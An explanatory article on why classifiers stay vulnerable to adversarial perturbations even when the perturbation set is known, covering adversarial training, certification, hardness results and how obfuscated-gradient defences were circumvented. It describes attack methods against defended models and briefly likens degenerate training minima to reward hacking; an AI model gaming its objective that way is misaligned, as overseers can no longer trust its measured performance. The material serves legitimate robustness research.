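# Why robustness to large, known perturbation sets is hard even when the perturbations are available at training time

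## What does it mean to be robust to a known set of perturbations?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed number of classes, such as photographs into "cat" or "lorry" and film reviews into "positive" or "negative". Neural networks classify ordinary inputs very accurately, but in 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that the best networks of the day misclassified images that differed only slightly, sometimes imperceptibly, from images they got right. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples and have since also found them in speech recognition and text classification.

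Researchers often study robustness by fixing in advance which changes an adversary may make to an input. For images, the usual rule is that the adversary may change every pixel value by up to a small amount. For text, one rule is that the adversary may replace each word with one from a list of near-synonyms. Whoever trains the model also knows the rule and could seemingly train on every allowed change, which makes the model's failures puzzling.

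Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, described the difficulty as a lesson from a long line of work in computer vision: robustness to very large sets of perturbations is hard to get "even when the set of perturbations is known at training time". Their own subject was text, but the four papers they cited for the claim all deal mainly with images:

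- Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a network on perturbed images of handwritten digits, made afresh as the network changed, and cut its error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%.
- Of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference, seven looked robust because they disrupted the searches used to test them, according to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.
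- Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, proved for a small network that no allowed change could push its error on digits above 35%.
- A method that also handles deeper networks brought the provable error on digits below 5.8%, at the same perturbation size, in the work of Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*.

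Results have improved since, but the puzzle remains. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and lets each colour value move by about 8 of its 256 levels, a limit that has stayed essentially the same throughout. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the best defence they tested in that setting. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, the top model reaches 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. Across 98 models from the same leaderboard, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean accuracy of 53.44% under attack and 87.49% without.

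### The perturbation set and its worst member

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct class. The perturbation set $U(x)$ contains every version of $x$ that the adversary may choose, normally including $x$ itself. For images the standard choice is the l-infinity ball,

$$U(x)=\{z : |z_i-x_i|\le \epsilon \ \text{ for every coordinate } i\},$$

in which each value may move by at most $\epsilon$, whatever the other values do. For text, Jia and colleagues give each word a list of permitted substitutes, and $U(x)$ holds every text that one can put together by picking one entry from each list.

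A definition like this assumes that the right answer stays the same across all of $U(x)$. This is easy to defend for very small $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a digital image with 8 bits per value already discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. For larger $\epsilon$, the defence is rougher because it depends on what people can see. Raghunathan and colleagues treat the ball as a proxy for "imperceptible", which is hard to define formally, and add that even for this proxy nobody knew how to build classifiers that were both robust and high-performing. The difficulty therefore remains even when everyone agrees on the set.

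Training needs a number to push down. A loss function $L(\theta,x,y)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on the input $x$, and ordinary training looks for parameters with a low average loss. The robust loss is the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation set:

$$\max_{z\in U(x)} L(\theta,z,y).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the average of this quantity the goal of training:

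$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in U(x)} L(\theta,z,y)\Big].$$

The expectation is over inputs and labels as they occur in the world. The maximum inside the brackets, usually called the inner maximisation, is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging allowed change to an input. The minimum outside is the trainer's problem. If the robust loss at an input is low enough to rule out a misclassification, no allowed change to that input can cause one. This guarantee is stronger than resistance to a list of attacks because it holds whatever method an attacker uses to search for a change.

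The order of the two operations matters a lot because the attacker moves second, after seeing the finished model, and picks the worst $z$ for its parameters $\theta$. The trainer knows the set $U(x)$ in advance but not its worst member, which depends on $\theta$, and every training step changes $\theta$. The trainer can aim to train on every perturbation in the set, but can't identify before training begins which ones will matter.

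Replacing the maximum with an average gives a different and much easier objective. Suppose a model errs on one in a million members of $U(x)$. Training on randomly drawn members will almost never include the error, and it barely raises the average loss. But it counts in full toward the robust loss, because an attacker can choose the member that causes it.

Learning theorists study the same setting more abstractly. In Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, $U$ is any map from inputs to sets of inputs, and the learner knows $U$. A classifier $f$ makes a robust error on $(x,y)$ if $f(z)\neq y$ for some $z\in U(x)$. The set $U(x)$ need not be a ball, or even small.

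### Attacks bound robustness from above, proofs from below

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the input's set. It is the ideal measure, but it generally can't be computed for large sets and ordinary networks, because that requires knowing whether the model is correct on every member of each set. Researchers instead report two substitutes, which *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) presents side by side.

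Attack accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right after a particular search procedure has looked for harmful changes to them. The search can miss harmful changes, but any it finds are real, so attack accuracy can only overestimate robustness.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which someone has proved that the model is correct on the whole perturbation set. Here success settles the matter, while failure may only mean that the proof technique was too crude for a model that is in fact robust. Certified accuracy can only be too low. Together:

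$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{attack accuracy}.$$

Take an invented case with 1,000 test images. An attack breaks 300 of them, and a prover certifies 450. Robust accuracy then lies somewhere between 45% and 70%, and the remaining 250 images are undecided: nobody has broken them and nobody has shown that they are safe. (Papers that speak of loss or error instead of accuracy have the bounds the other way up. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and a proof gives an upper bound, so the 35% and 5.8% error figures for digits correspond to certified accuracies of about 65% and 94%.)

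The gap on the attack side matters in practice. RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, and one CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28%. A further attack lowered that to 73.10%, which showed that the first score had overstated the model's robustness. The correction changes the ranking. Bunzel lists this model as the most robust of 98 based on the 75.28%, but the lower score puts it behind the leader, which has 73.71%. The leader's score is also an upper bound, so the best model on the list fails on at least 26% of test images.

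### How large are these sets?

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. If each may move by up to 8 levels in either direction, each has 17 possible values, and the image has about

$$17^{3072}\approx 10^{3780}$$

variants. (The true count is a little lower for most images, since a value near the end of the scale cannot move the full 8 levels both ways.) A film review with a few substitutes per word has far fewer; Jia and colleagues give a median of $10^{31}$. That is still hopeless to enumerate. At a billion variants per second, a single review of median size would take about 300 trillion years.

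This rules out training on every perturbation, but the number of perturbations is a poor guide to difficulty. The image set is more than 3,700 orders of magnitude larger than the typical review's, yet better search tools exist for images. Pixel values are close to continuous, so an attacker can use the gradient of the loss (the direction in which a small change to each value raises the loss fastest) to choose the next change. Mądry and colleagues ran gradient searches from many random starting points around the same image and found that they ended at similar losses, which suggests but does not prove that such searches come close to the worst case. Word substitutions are discrete, so a search cannot move partway from "best" to "better". Jia and colleagues argue that the standard adversarial training from vision, which relies on gradients, does not extend to such changes. They did not try adversarial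 training in their experiments because searching for harmful substitutions at every training step would have been too slow.

A linear classifier shows this more clearly. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. Its worst perturbation shifts every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction the pixel's weight makes harmful. Goodfellow and colleagues note that this solution is exact for logistic regression, a standard linear model. A single pass over 3,072 weights therefore finds the worst of all $10^{3780}$ variants. The same method works for a review if the model adds up one score per word, since the attacker can then choose each substitute separately. It fails in a deep network, where the harmful direction for one pixel can depend on changes to the others. The size of the set alone therefore cannot explain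 the difficulty, which must come from the set and the model together.

### Known sets and unforeseen changes

"Known" here means that the trainer knows which inputs the adversary may choose from. The trainer may still not know which of them the adversary will choose, or which search method will find them.

Other work studies attacks outside the known set. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested defended image classifiers on kinds of attack not used in their training and found little robustness. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another and can even reduce robustness to the other. Training against elastic deformations, which warp the image, was one such case.

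These problems are serious for anyone deploying a classifier, but they are fairly easy to explain, because the trainer prepared the model for one set of perturbations and the attacker used another. The claim in Jia and colleagues is more surprising because it concerns failures within the set that was available during training. When Athalye and colleagues broke the conference defences, they deliberately stayed within the limits that each defence's designers had specified. They remark that exceeding those limits would often have been easy, but would not have disproved the designers' claims.

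### Candidate explanations

One possible explanation is that no network could do the job at all. Goodfellow and colleagues argue against it from the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with enough hidden units can represent essentially any function, including one that stays constant around each training point. (This does require that the perturbation sets of differently labelled inputs do not overlap.) But the theorem gives no assurance that training will find such a function, and that leaves several places to look for the trouble. They are not rivals, and more than one may be at work:

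- Search: training may use the wrong perturbed examples, because the worst ones are hard to find and change with the model.
- Evaluation: weak attacks may make fragile models look robust, so that researchers build on defences that do not work.
- Proof: guarantees over the whole set may be too loose, or too expensive to compute for large networks.
- Data: learning to be right on whole sets may take more examples than learning to be right on single points.
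- The learning rule: choosing the model with the fewest worst-case errors on the training set may be the wrong way to use the data.
- Size and accuracy: a robust model may have to be much larger than an ordinary one, or give up some accuracy on unaltered inputs.

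## Why is it not enough to train on perturbed examples?

The simplest way to use a known perturbation set is data augmentation, which means adding random members of $U(x)$ to the training data with the same label as $x$. People routinely train image classifiers on shifted images this way because they expect the classifiers to encounter such images in use. But augmentation gives very little protection against an adversary, and a linear classifier is enough to show why.

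### Random and worst-case changes to a linear score

Write the score of a linear classifier as $s(x)=w^\top x+b$, with one weight $w_i$ per pixel value. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the score by $w^\top\delta$. Since no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size,

$$w^\top\delta=\sum_i w_i\delta_i\ \le\ \sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i|\ \le\ \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Both inequalities become equalities for the worst perturbation described earlier, $\delta_i=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$ for every $i$, so $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights is the exact maximum. (To push the score down instead, the attacker flips every sign.)

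Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by $\epsilon$. The contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a linear score whose weights all have size 1, and $\epsilon=8/255$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst perturbation shifts the score by $3072\times 8/255\approx 96$. A perturbation with random signs typically shifts it by about $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx 1.7$. Both change every pixel value by the same amount, but the worst perturbation's changes all shift the score in the same direction, while the random changes mostly cancel.

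Suppose the model gives an image a score of 20 on the correct side. An attacker can make the model misclassify it by moving each value less than 2 of the permitted 8 levels. For a random perturbation of full size to do the same, its effect on the score would have to be more than 11 standard deviations from the mean, which by Hoeffding's inequality happens less than once in $10^{28}$ draws. No training run will ever include such a draw, so the image will look safe to the trainer however many random variants the model has seen.

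The gap depends on how evenly the weights are spread. The worst shift is $\sum_i|w_i|\,/\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ times the typical random one. This ratio is $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ equal weights (about 55 here) and 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero weight. Random sampling therefore fails most badly when many inputs each have a little influence, as in images.

The same thing happens in real networks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested training on random noise as a control experiment on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. The error rate was 86.2% after training with noise that moved each pixel by exactly $\epsilon$ in a random direction, and 90.4% with noise drawn evenly from the whole range. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, repeated the comparison on ImageNet, a much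 larger collection of photographs. When each pixel could change by at most 8 levels, the network trained without perturbations got 37.9% of adversarial images right, and the two networks trained on random perturbations got 35.0% and 34.4%. In both experiments, the random examples came from the same perturbation set as the attacks.

### Following the gradient

For a linear model the remedy is easy, because the maximum has a formula and nobody has to search for it. Logistic regression with labels $y=\pm1$ ordinarily minimises the average of $\log(1+e^{-y(w^\top x+b)})$. Putting the worst perturbation into the loss gives

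$$\log\!\Big(1+e^{\,\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|\;-\;y(w^\top x+b)}\Big),$$

so that the model has to beat the attacker's best shift before the loss gets small. This resembles the familiar practice of penalising large weights, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out a difference. The penalty sits inside the loss and fades once the model classifies an input with enough room to spare, whereas ordinary weight decay never lets up. When they tried the ordinary penalty on the first layer of a deep network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck above 5% error on its own training data, although adversarial training worked well with $\epsilon=0.25$.

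A deep network has no such formula, but it does have a gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the network as if it were linear around the input and applies the linear solution:

$$z = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method uses one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to find how the loss responds to each pixel value. It then moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. On logistic regression, where the method is exact, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error rate from 1.6% to 99% on telling 3s from 7s. The method is only approximate on a convolutional network, but it was nearly as damaging there. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the network misclassified 87.15% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images and gave the wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

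Goodfellow and colleagues inferred from the success of such a crude attack what became known as the linear explanation of adversarial examples. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier guesses had blamed their extreme non-linearity. On this account, designers choose components that behave almost linearly so that training goes smoothly. The most common component, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. In a nearly linear network, a very large number of tiny changes aligned with the weights can add up to a large change in the output.

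Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected to this in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They argued that the score also grows with image size, along with the attacker's shift, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. To make 99% of the digits fail, they needed a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is roughly the same change per pixel. They also built two artificial classes of image, distinguished by whether the right half is black or white. A linear classifier has no adversarial examples for these classes, because the only way to cross the boundary is to turn the right half grey, and people can see that change too.

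The objection seems right that you can't tell from high dimension alone whether a classifier is fragile, since that depends on how the worst shift compares with the score it has to overturn. But the objection doesn't affect the argument about random sampling. With equal weights, the worst shift is larger than a typical random one by a factor of $\sqrt n$, whether or not it is enough to change the answer.

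How far can linear reasoning carry over to a deep network? A network built from ReLUs is linear in pieces: the input space divides into regions, and within each region the score is an ordinary linear function (plus a constant). Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give a condition under which the linear attack provably succeeds. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the network's score. The straight-line distance to a score of zero is

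$$\frac{|\Phi(x)|}{\|\nabla\Phi(x)\|},$$

with lengths in the Euclidean sense. If the region around $x$ extends further than this, and so does the zone in which the true class stays the same, then a step along the gradient just past that distance produces an adversarial example. If the region is smaller, the gradient at $x$ may no longer describe the function by the time the step ends. The attack may still work, but the guarantee is gone. The size of these regions depends on the network's parameters, which training changes.

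### Training against a single step

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to perturb images during training, weighting the loss equally between each original image and its perturbed version. This cut the error on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, as mentioned earlier. They described the method as mining the perturbation set for hard examples, whereas nearly all the examples produced by random noise are easy. Error on unaltered digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

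Another of their results looks more worrying in hindsight. The defended network's error was 17.9% on perturbations computed on the network itself, but 19.6% on perturbations computed on an undefended one. An attacker with full knowledge of the target did slightly worse than one working from a different network, which should not happen if the gradient is a good guide to the target's weaknesses.

Later experiments on larger networks turned up several ways in which single-step training goes wrong.

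Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on FGSM examples and found that it classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones, at 86% to 89% compared with 76.6%. They explained that FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation and changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to recognise the perturbation and infer the label from it. They called this label leaking. It disappeared when they switched to a one-step attack that doesn't use the correct label and instead pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

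But removing the leak did not make the network robust. Training with the label-free attack raised accuracy against that same attack, at a limit of 8 levels, from 27.2% to 74.5%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than a percentage point. An iterative version of the attack, which takes many small steps instead of one large one, still cut accuracy to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for the undefended network. Training had improved accuracy only against one method of searching the perturbation set, and the other perturbations in the set stayed about as harmful as before.

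Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, worked out what had happened. Single-step training minimises the loss at the point that FGSM (or a similar attack) returns. There are two quite different ways to make that loss small. In one, every member of the perturbation set has a low loss, which is what the trainer wants. In the other, the loss surface bends so sharply near the training inputs that the gradient there points somewhere useless, and the attack returns a harmless perturbation while harmful ones remain:

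$$L(\theta,z_{\text{FGSM}},y)\ \ll\ \max_{z\in U(x)}L(\theta,z,y).$$

The training objective does not distinguish between these two. Tramèr and colleagues call the second a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designer did not intend.

They then measured whether this had happened in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on a standard network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations was 0.13 in the standard network and 0.02 in the trained network, where their directions were almost unrelated. The average gradient was larger in the trained network than in the standard one, which counts against a flat loss surface as the explanation.

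Two cheap attacks confirmed the diagnosis:

- Perturbations computed on a different, undefended network gave the trained network an error rate of about 36%, compared with 26.6% for the one-step attack computed on the network itself.
- A small random step before the gradient step, to get away from the sharply curved area around the input, raised the error to 64.8%. This beat an attack that took two gradient steps (58.3%), so the network's gradient at the input was a worse place to start than a random direction.

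Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weaker than usual against other networks. So the network had done more than grow used to the attack it met in training. It had made the attack itself worse. (Misleading gradients of this kind also spoil the testing of defences.)

Their fix was to take some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network being trained cannot influence. For the same type of network, this cut the highest error caused by perturbations transferred from outside networks, from 40.8% to about 34%. It gave no protection against an iterative attack on the trained network itself.

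Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, found that single-step training can still succeed, but that its success depends on tiny details. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8 levels and tested them with a strong iterative attack that took 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points.

| Single-step training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under iterative attack |
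|---|---|---|
| Start at the image, step of 8 levels | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Start at a random point, step of 8 levels | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Start at a random point, step of 10 levels | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Start at a random point, step of 16 levels | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In the failed runs, robustness rises for a while and then suddenly drops to zero, which Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. The name is a little misleading, because accuracy under iterative attack collapses even on the training images, where an ordinary overfitted model would still do well. Stopping the first run before the collapse preserved 38.86% accuracy under attack, but accuracy on unaltered images was 71.14%, much lower than without early stopping.

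Wong and colleagues suggest that a step of 10 levels works and one of 16 fails because the training examples have to cover the whole perturbation set. A step of 8 from the original image changes every pixel value by exactly 8 levels, or not at all where the gradient is zero. A step of 16 from a random starting point always overshoots the limit, so after clipping every value again sits at an extreme. In both cases the network trains only on the corners of the ball, never on its interior. This explanation fits the results, including an earlier failure by Tramèr and colleagues, who also used a random first step, but one that left each value either unchanged or at the limit. Their MNIST network scored over 90% against its own training attack and 18.0% against an iterative one. The explanation is still a hypothesis drawn from a handful of settings, and Wong and colleagues report that the learning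 rate schedule and the length of training can also cause a run to collapse.

### Projected gradient descent

The obvious response to a weak search is a stronger one. Mądry and colleagues trained against projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps and recomputes the gradient at each. For every image in a batch, training goes like this:

1. Pick a random starting point $z^0$ in the perturbation set $U(x)$.
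2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current $z^t$ and move each pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back into the set. For the l-infinity ball this only means clipping: any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original goes back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss at the final $z$, then discard $z$. The next time the image comes up, the search begins again from a new random point against the changed network.

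Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$z^{t+1}=\Pi_{U(x)}\Big(z^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z L(\theta,z^t,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the projection.

Step 5 treats $z$ as fixed while $\theta$ changes, although the worst perturbation depends on $\theta$. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that training with FGSM cannot anticipate how the adversary will react to changes in $\theta$, since the sign function has no useful derivative. Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify treating $z$ as fixed. If $z^*$ is a true maximiser of the loss over $U(x)$, and the loss is smooth enough, then the gradient of the loss at $z^*$ with respect to $\theta$ gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls, so the trainer can ignore how $z^*$ changes.

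Neither condition strictly holds, because ReLU networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily in their runs. The theorem still shows why the quality of the search matters, since it guarantees nothing when $z$ is far from the maximum, as it is in a degenerate minimum.

For MNIST they used 40 steps of size 0.01 and $\epsilon=0.3$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of 2 levels each and a limit of 8. These were the accuracies of the resulting networks in 2017:

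| Attack at test time | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The strongest attack used 100 steps from each of 20 starting points for MNIST, and 20 steps for CIFAR-10. A network of the same design trained on unaltered digits had only 6.4% accuracy against FGSM alone, so this was a large improvement. Unlike the gains from single-step training, it mostly remained under stronger attacks.

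The two columns deserve different readings. MNIST is an unusually forgiving case, because its pixels are nearly all close to black or white. Tramèr and colleagues observe that rounding each pixel to one or the other gives similar robustness without any adversarial training: a change of 0.3 rarely carries a pixel past the halfway point. CIFAR-10 has no such trick, and there the network got half the test images wrong against the same 7-step search that it had trained on. A better search during training can't be the whole remedy for that. The harmful perturbations were ones that this search finds easily, and the network still had not learnt to resist them on new images. (Part of the trouble is a gap between training and test images, and part is the size of the network; both come up later.)

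PGD training is also slow. Training with an $N$-step search needs about $N$ times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. On Wong and colleagues' hardware, the original CIFAR-10 recipe took 4,966 minutes, or about 83 hours. Much of that time was unrelated to the adversary. With a faster learning rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, they reached 45% accuracy under attack in about 17 minutes with PGD and 6 minutes with single-step training from random starts.

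### How hard is the inner maximisation?

Finding the worst member of $U(x)$ for a given network is computationally very hard in general. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give one for all the others.

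The standard way to prove hardness is to show that a fast attack could solve a problem already known to be hard. One such problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables and $m$ clauses, each similar to "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", has an assignment that makes every clause true. The following construction turns any such formula into a small network and a perturbation set.

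Give the network one input $z_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The allowed inputs form an l-infinity ball of radius ½ around the point where every $z_i$ is ½. Each clause becomes one ReLU. For "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", compute

$$C = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-c).$$

If all inputs are 0 or 1, this equals 0 when the clause fails (only when $a$ and $c$ are false and $b$ is true) and 1 otherwise.

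The attacker might try to cheat with values in between, so the network also charges for them. The quantity

$$t_i=z_i-\mathrm{ReLU}(2z_i-1)$$

is the distance from $z_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The network's score is the number of satisfied clauses, minus the charge, minus a threshold:

$$S(z)=\sum_{j=1}^m C_j(z)\;-\;m\sum_{i=1}^n t_i(z)\;-\;\big(m-\tfrac12\big).$$

An assignment that satisfies the whole formula scores $+½$. If no such assignment exists, every whole-valued assignment leaves at least one clause false and scores at most $-½$. An attacker can't do better with in-between values. Rounding every input to the nearest whole value changes a clause's value by at most the sum of the $t_i$ for its variables, and each variable occurs in at most $m$ clauses, so the penalty is always large enough to cancel any gain.

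The score is negative at the centre of the ball, and an adversary can turn it positive exactly when the formula has a solution. A method that always found the worst perturbation quickly would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly, even though this network has only one hidden layer. The problem is also in NP, and so NP-complete, because a list of which units are on and which are off is enough to check a claim that a ReLU network has a harmful perturbation. Once these are fixed, the problem is linear, and standard methods find the perturbation efficiently.

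Even approximating the maximum is hard in the worst case. Pass the score $S$ through one more ReLU, and the maximum over the ball is ½ if the formula has a solution and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm guaranteed to reach even 1% of the maximum would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proved a related result about the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to the input. Unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, no fast algorithm can always estimate the size of that perturbation to within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of units.

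Training a network with a guarantee of robustness is even harder than attacking one, because the attacker only needs a $z$ that fools a given network, while the trainer needs a $\theta$ such that no $z$ fools the network. Even a machine that instantly solved every problem in NP could only use that power to check one candidate $\theta$ at a time, and would still have to find the right one. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), Samuele Marro and Michele Lombardi proved that guaranteeing robustness at training time is at least as hard as every problem in a class that computer scientists generally believe to be strictly larger than NP.

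The hardness results are compatible with PGD's apparent success in a few dozen steps because they concern the worst network anyone could construct. The network above encodes a logic puzzle in its weights, and there is no evident reason why gradient training on photographs would produce anything like it. Many NP-complete problems have large families of instances that simple methods solve quickly.

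Mądry and colleagues' earlier finding that searches from many random starting points end at similar losses suggests that trained image classifiers are often in such a family. They used 100,000 starts around each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and no loss was far above the rest. If there are many maxima and they are about equally harmful, training doesn't need to find the worst one. The success of some single-step training also suggests this, and Wong and colleagues conclude from it that rough approximations to the inner maximisation can be enough for training, though not for testing.

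All of these runs used the same kind of search, however, and would miss a narrow peak that gradients don't lead to, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. An exact calculation is better evidence, and it is possible for very small networks. Wong and colleagues computed the true robust accuracy of two small MNIST networks at $\epsilon=0.1$ using mixed-integer programming, which in effect works through the on-off patterns of the ReLUs while ruling out as many as it can. For the PGD-trained network, the PGD attack gave 97.66% and the exact method 96.7%. For the network trained with single steps, they gave 97.53% and 96.8%. On each network, PGD had missed harmful perturbations for fewer than one test image in a hundred.

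The exact computation could not finish in a reasonable time at $\epsilon=0.3$, the perturbation size these networks were trained on. For the same reason, Wong and colleagues could not check networks for anything bigger than MNIST. So there is direct evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum only for small networks and small perturbations. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the evidence is that other attacks have not done much better.

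Trained networks are not necessarily easy to search for adversarial perturbations, because training can produce networks on which its own search fails. Single-step training has done this repeatedly. The same could in principle happen with PGD, but it would be harder because PGD recomputes its gradient many times from a random start. Mądry and colleagues found no sign of it in their networks.

### A set small enough to search

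Considering a much smaller perturbation set helps separate the difficulty of searching from other difficulties. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues showed in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (2017) that an adversary who can only rotate and shift an image can still fool image classifiers. These changes can alter nearly every pixel by a large amount, so most of the resulting images lie far outside the usual l-infinity ball, but each change has only three parameters, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts.

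Three numbers are few enough to search on a grid. For example, 31 angles, from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 2, and 5 positions along each axis give $31\times5\times5=775$ variants of each image, compared with about $10^{3780}$ in the l-infinity ball. One can run the classifier on all 775 and keep the worst, without needing gradients or a starting point. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, this takes 7.75 million classifications, a modest job for a graphics processor.

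Random draws also become useful again. If a tenth of the 775 variants fool the model, ten random draws include at least one of them about 65% of the time, so the worst of ten draws is a fairly good approximation to the maximum and takes little compute to find. Even if only one of the 775 variants is harmful, ten draws include it about 1.3% of the time, and the chance of drawing it at least once over 100 passes through the data is about 73%. In the linear example above, the corresponding chance was below one in $10^{28}$ per draw.

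So a classifier can fail even on a set that is easy to search, because ordinary training doesn't require it to get the whole set right. When the set is huge, neither the trainer nor whoever tests the model can find the failures by checking every perturbation. A model that classifies all 775 variants correctly can only fail between the grid points, but one that withstands PGD in the l-infinity ball may still fail against a different search of the same ball.

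## Why did so many defences look robust and then fail?

Attack accuracy exceeds robust accuracy by the share of images whose harmful changes the search missed, so a defence can raise its score just by making the search miss more of them. Single-step training did this by accident. Other defences did it through their design, and their designers often tested them with the same kind of search the design had disabled.

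Suppose a network classifies 95% of unaltered images correctly but fails on all of them under attack, and we then round every pixel value to the nearest of a thousand levels before it reaches the network. The rounded value is constant between jumps, so the gradient with respect to each pixel is zero. PGD starts at a random point and never moves, so the measured accuracy under attack is close to 95%. The harmful images all still exist, and an attacker who ignores the rounding when computing gradients will find them.

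### The nine defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues checked how common this was among the papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined nine defences said to withstand a white-box attacker, who knows the network's design and parameters. They excluded two defences that came with proofs and one said to be robust only against attackers without that knowledge. One of the nine was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its designers had not intended it as a defence.

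Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, where the design of the defence itself makes the gradient useless to a search. They found three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defence contains a step like the rounding above. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000.
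- Stochastic gradients come from randomness. One defence resized each image by a random amount and padded it at random, so the gradient for one draw was a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. PixelDefend used a generative model to redraw each image, pixel by pixel, as a more typical one before classifying it. Over so many steps a gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

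Attackers have a general way around each of these. They can run the real defence forwards but use a smooth approximation of the troublesome step when computing gradients, average the gradient over many random draws, or rewrite the search in terms of variables that avoid the long computation. Using these methods, Athalye and colleagues circumvented six defences completely and one partially. The table gives some of their results for attacks that can change each pixel value by at most about 8 levels.

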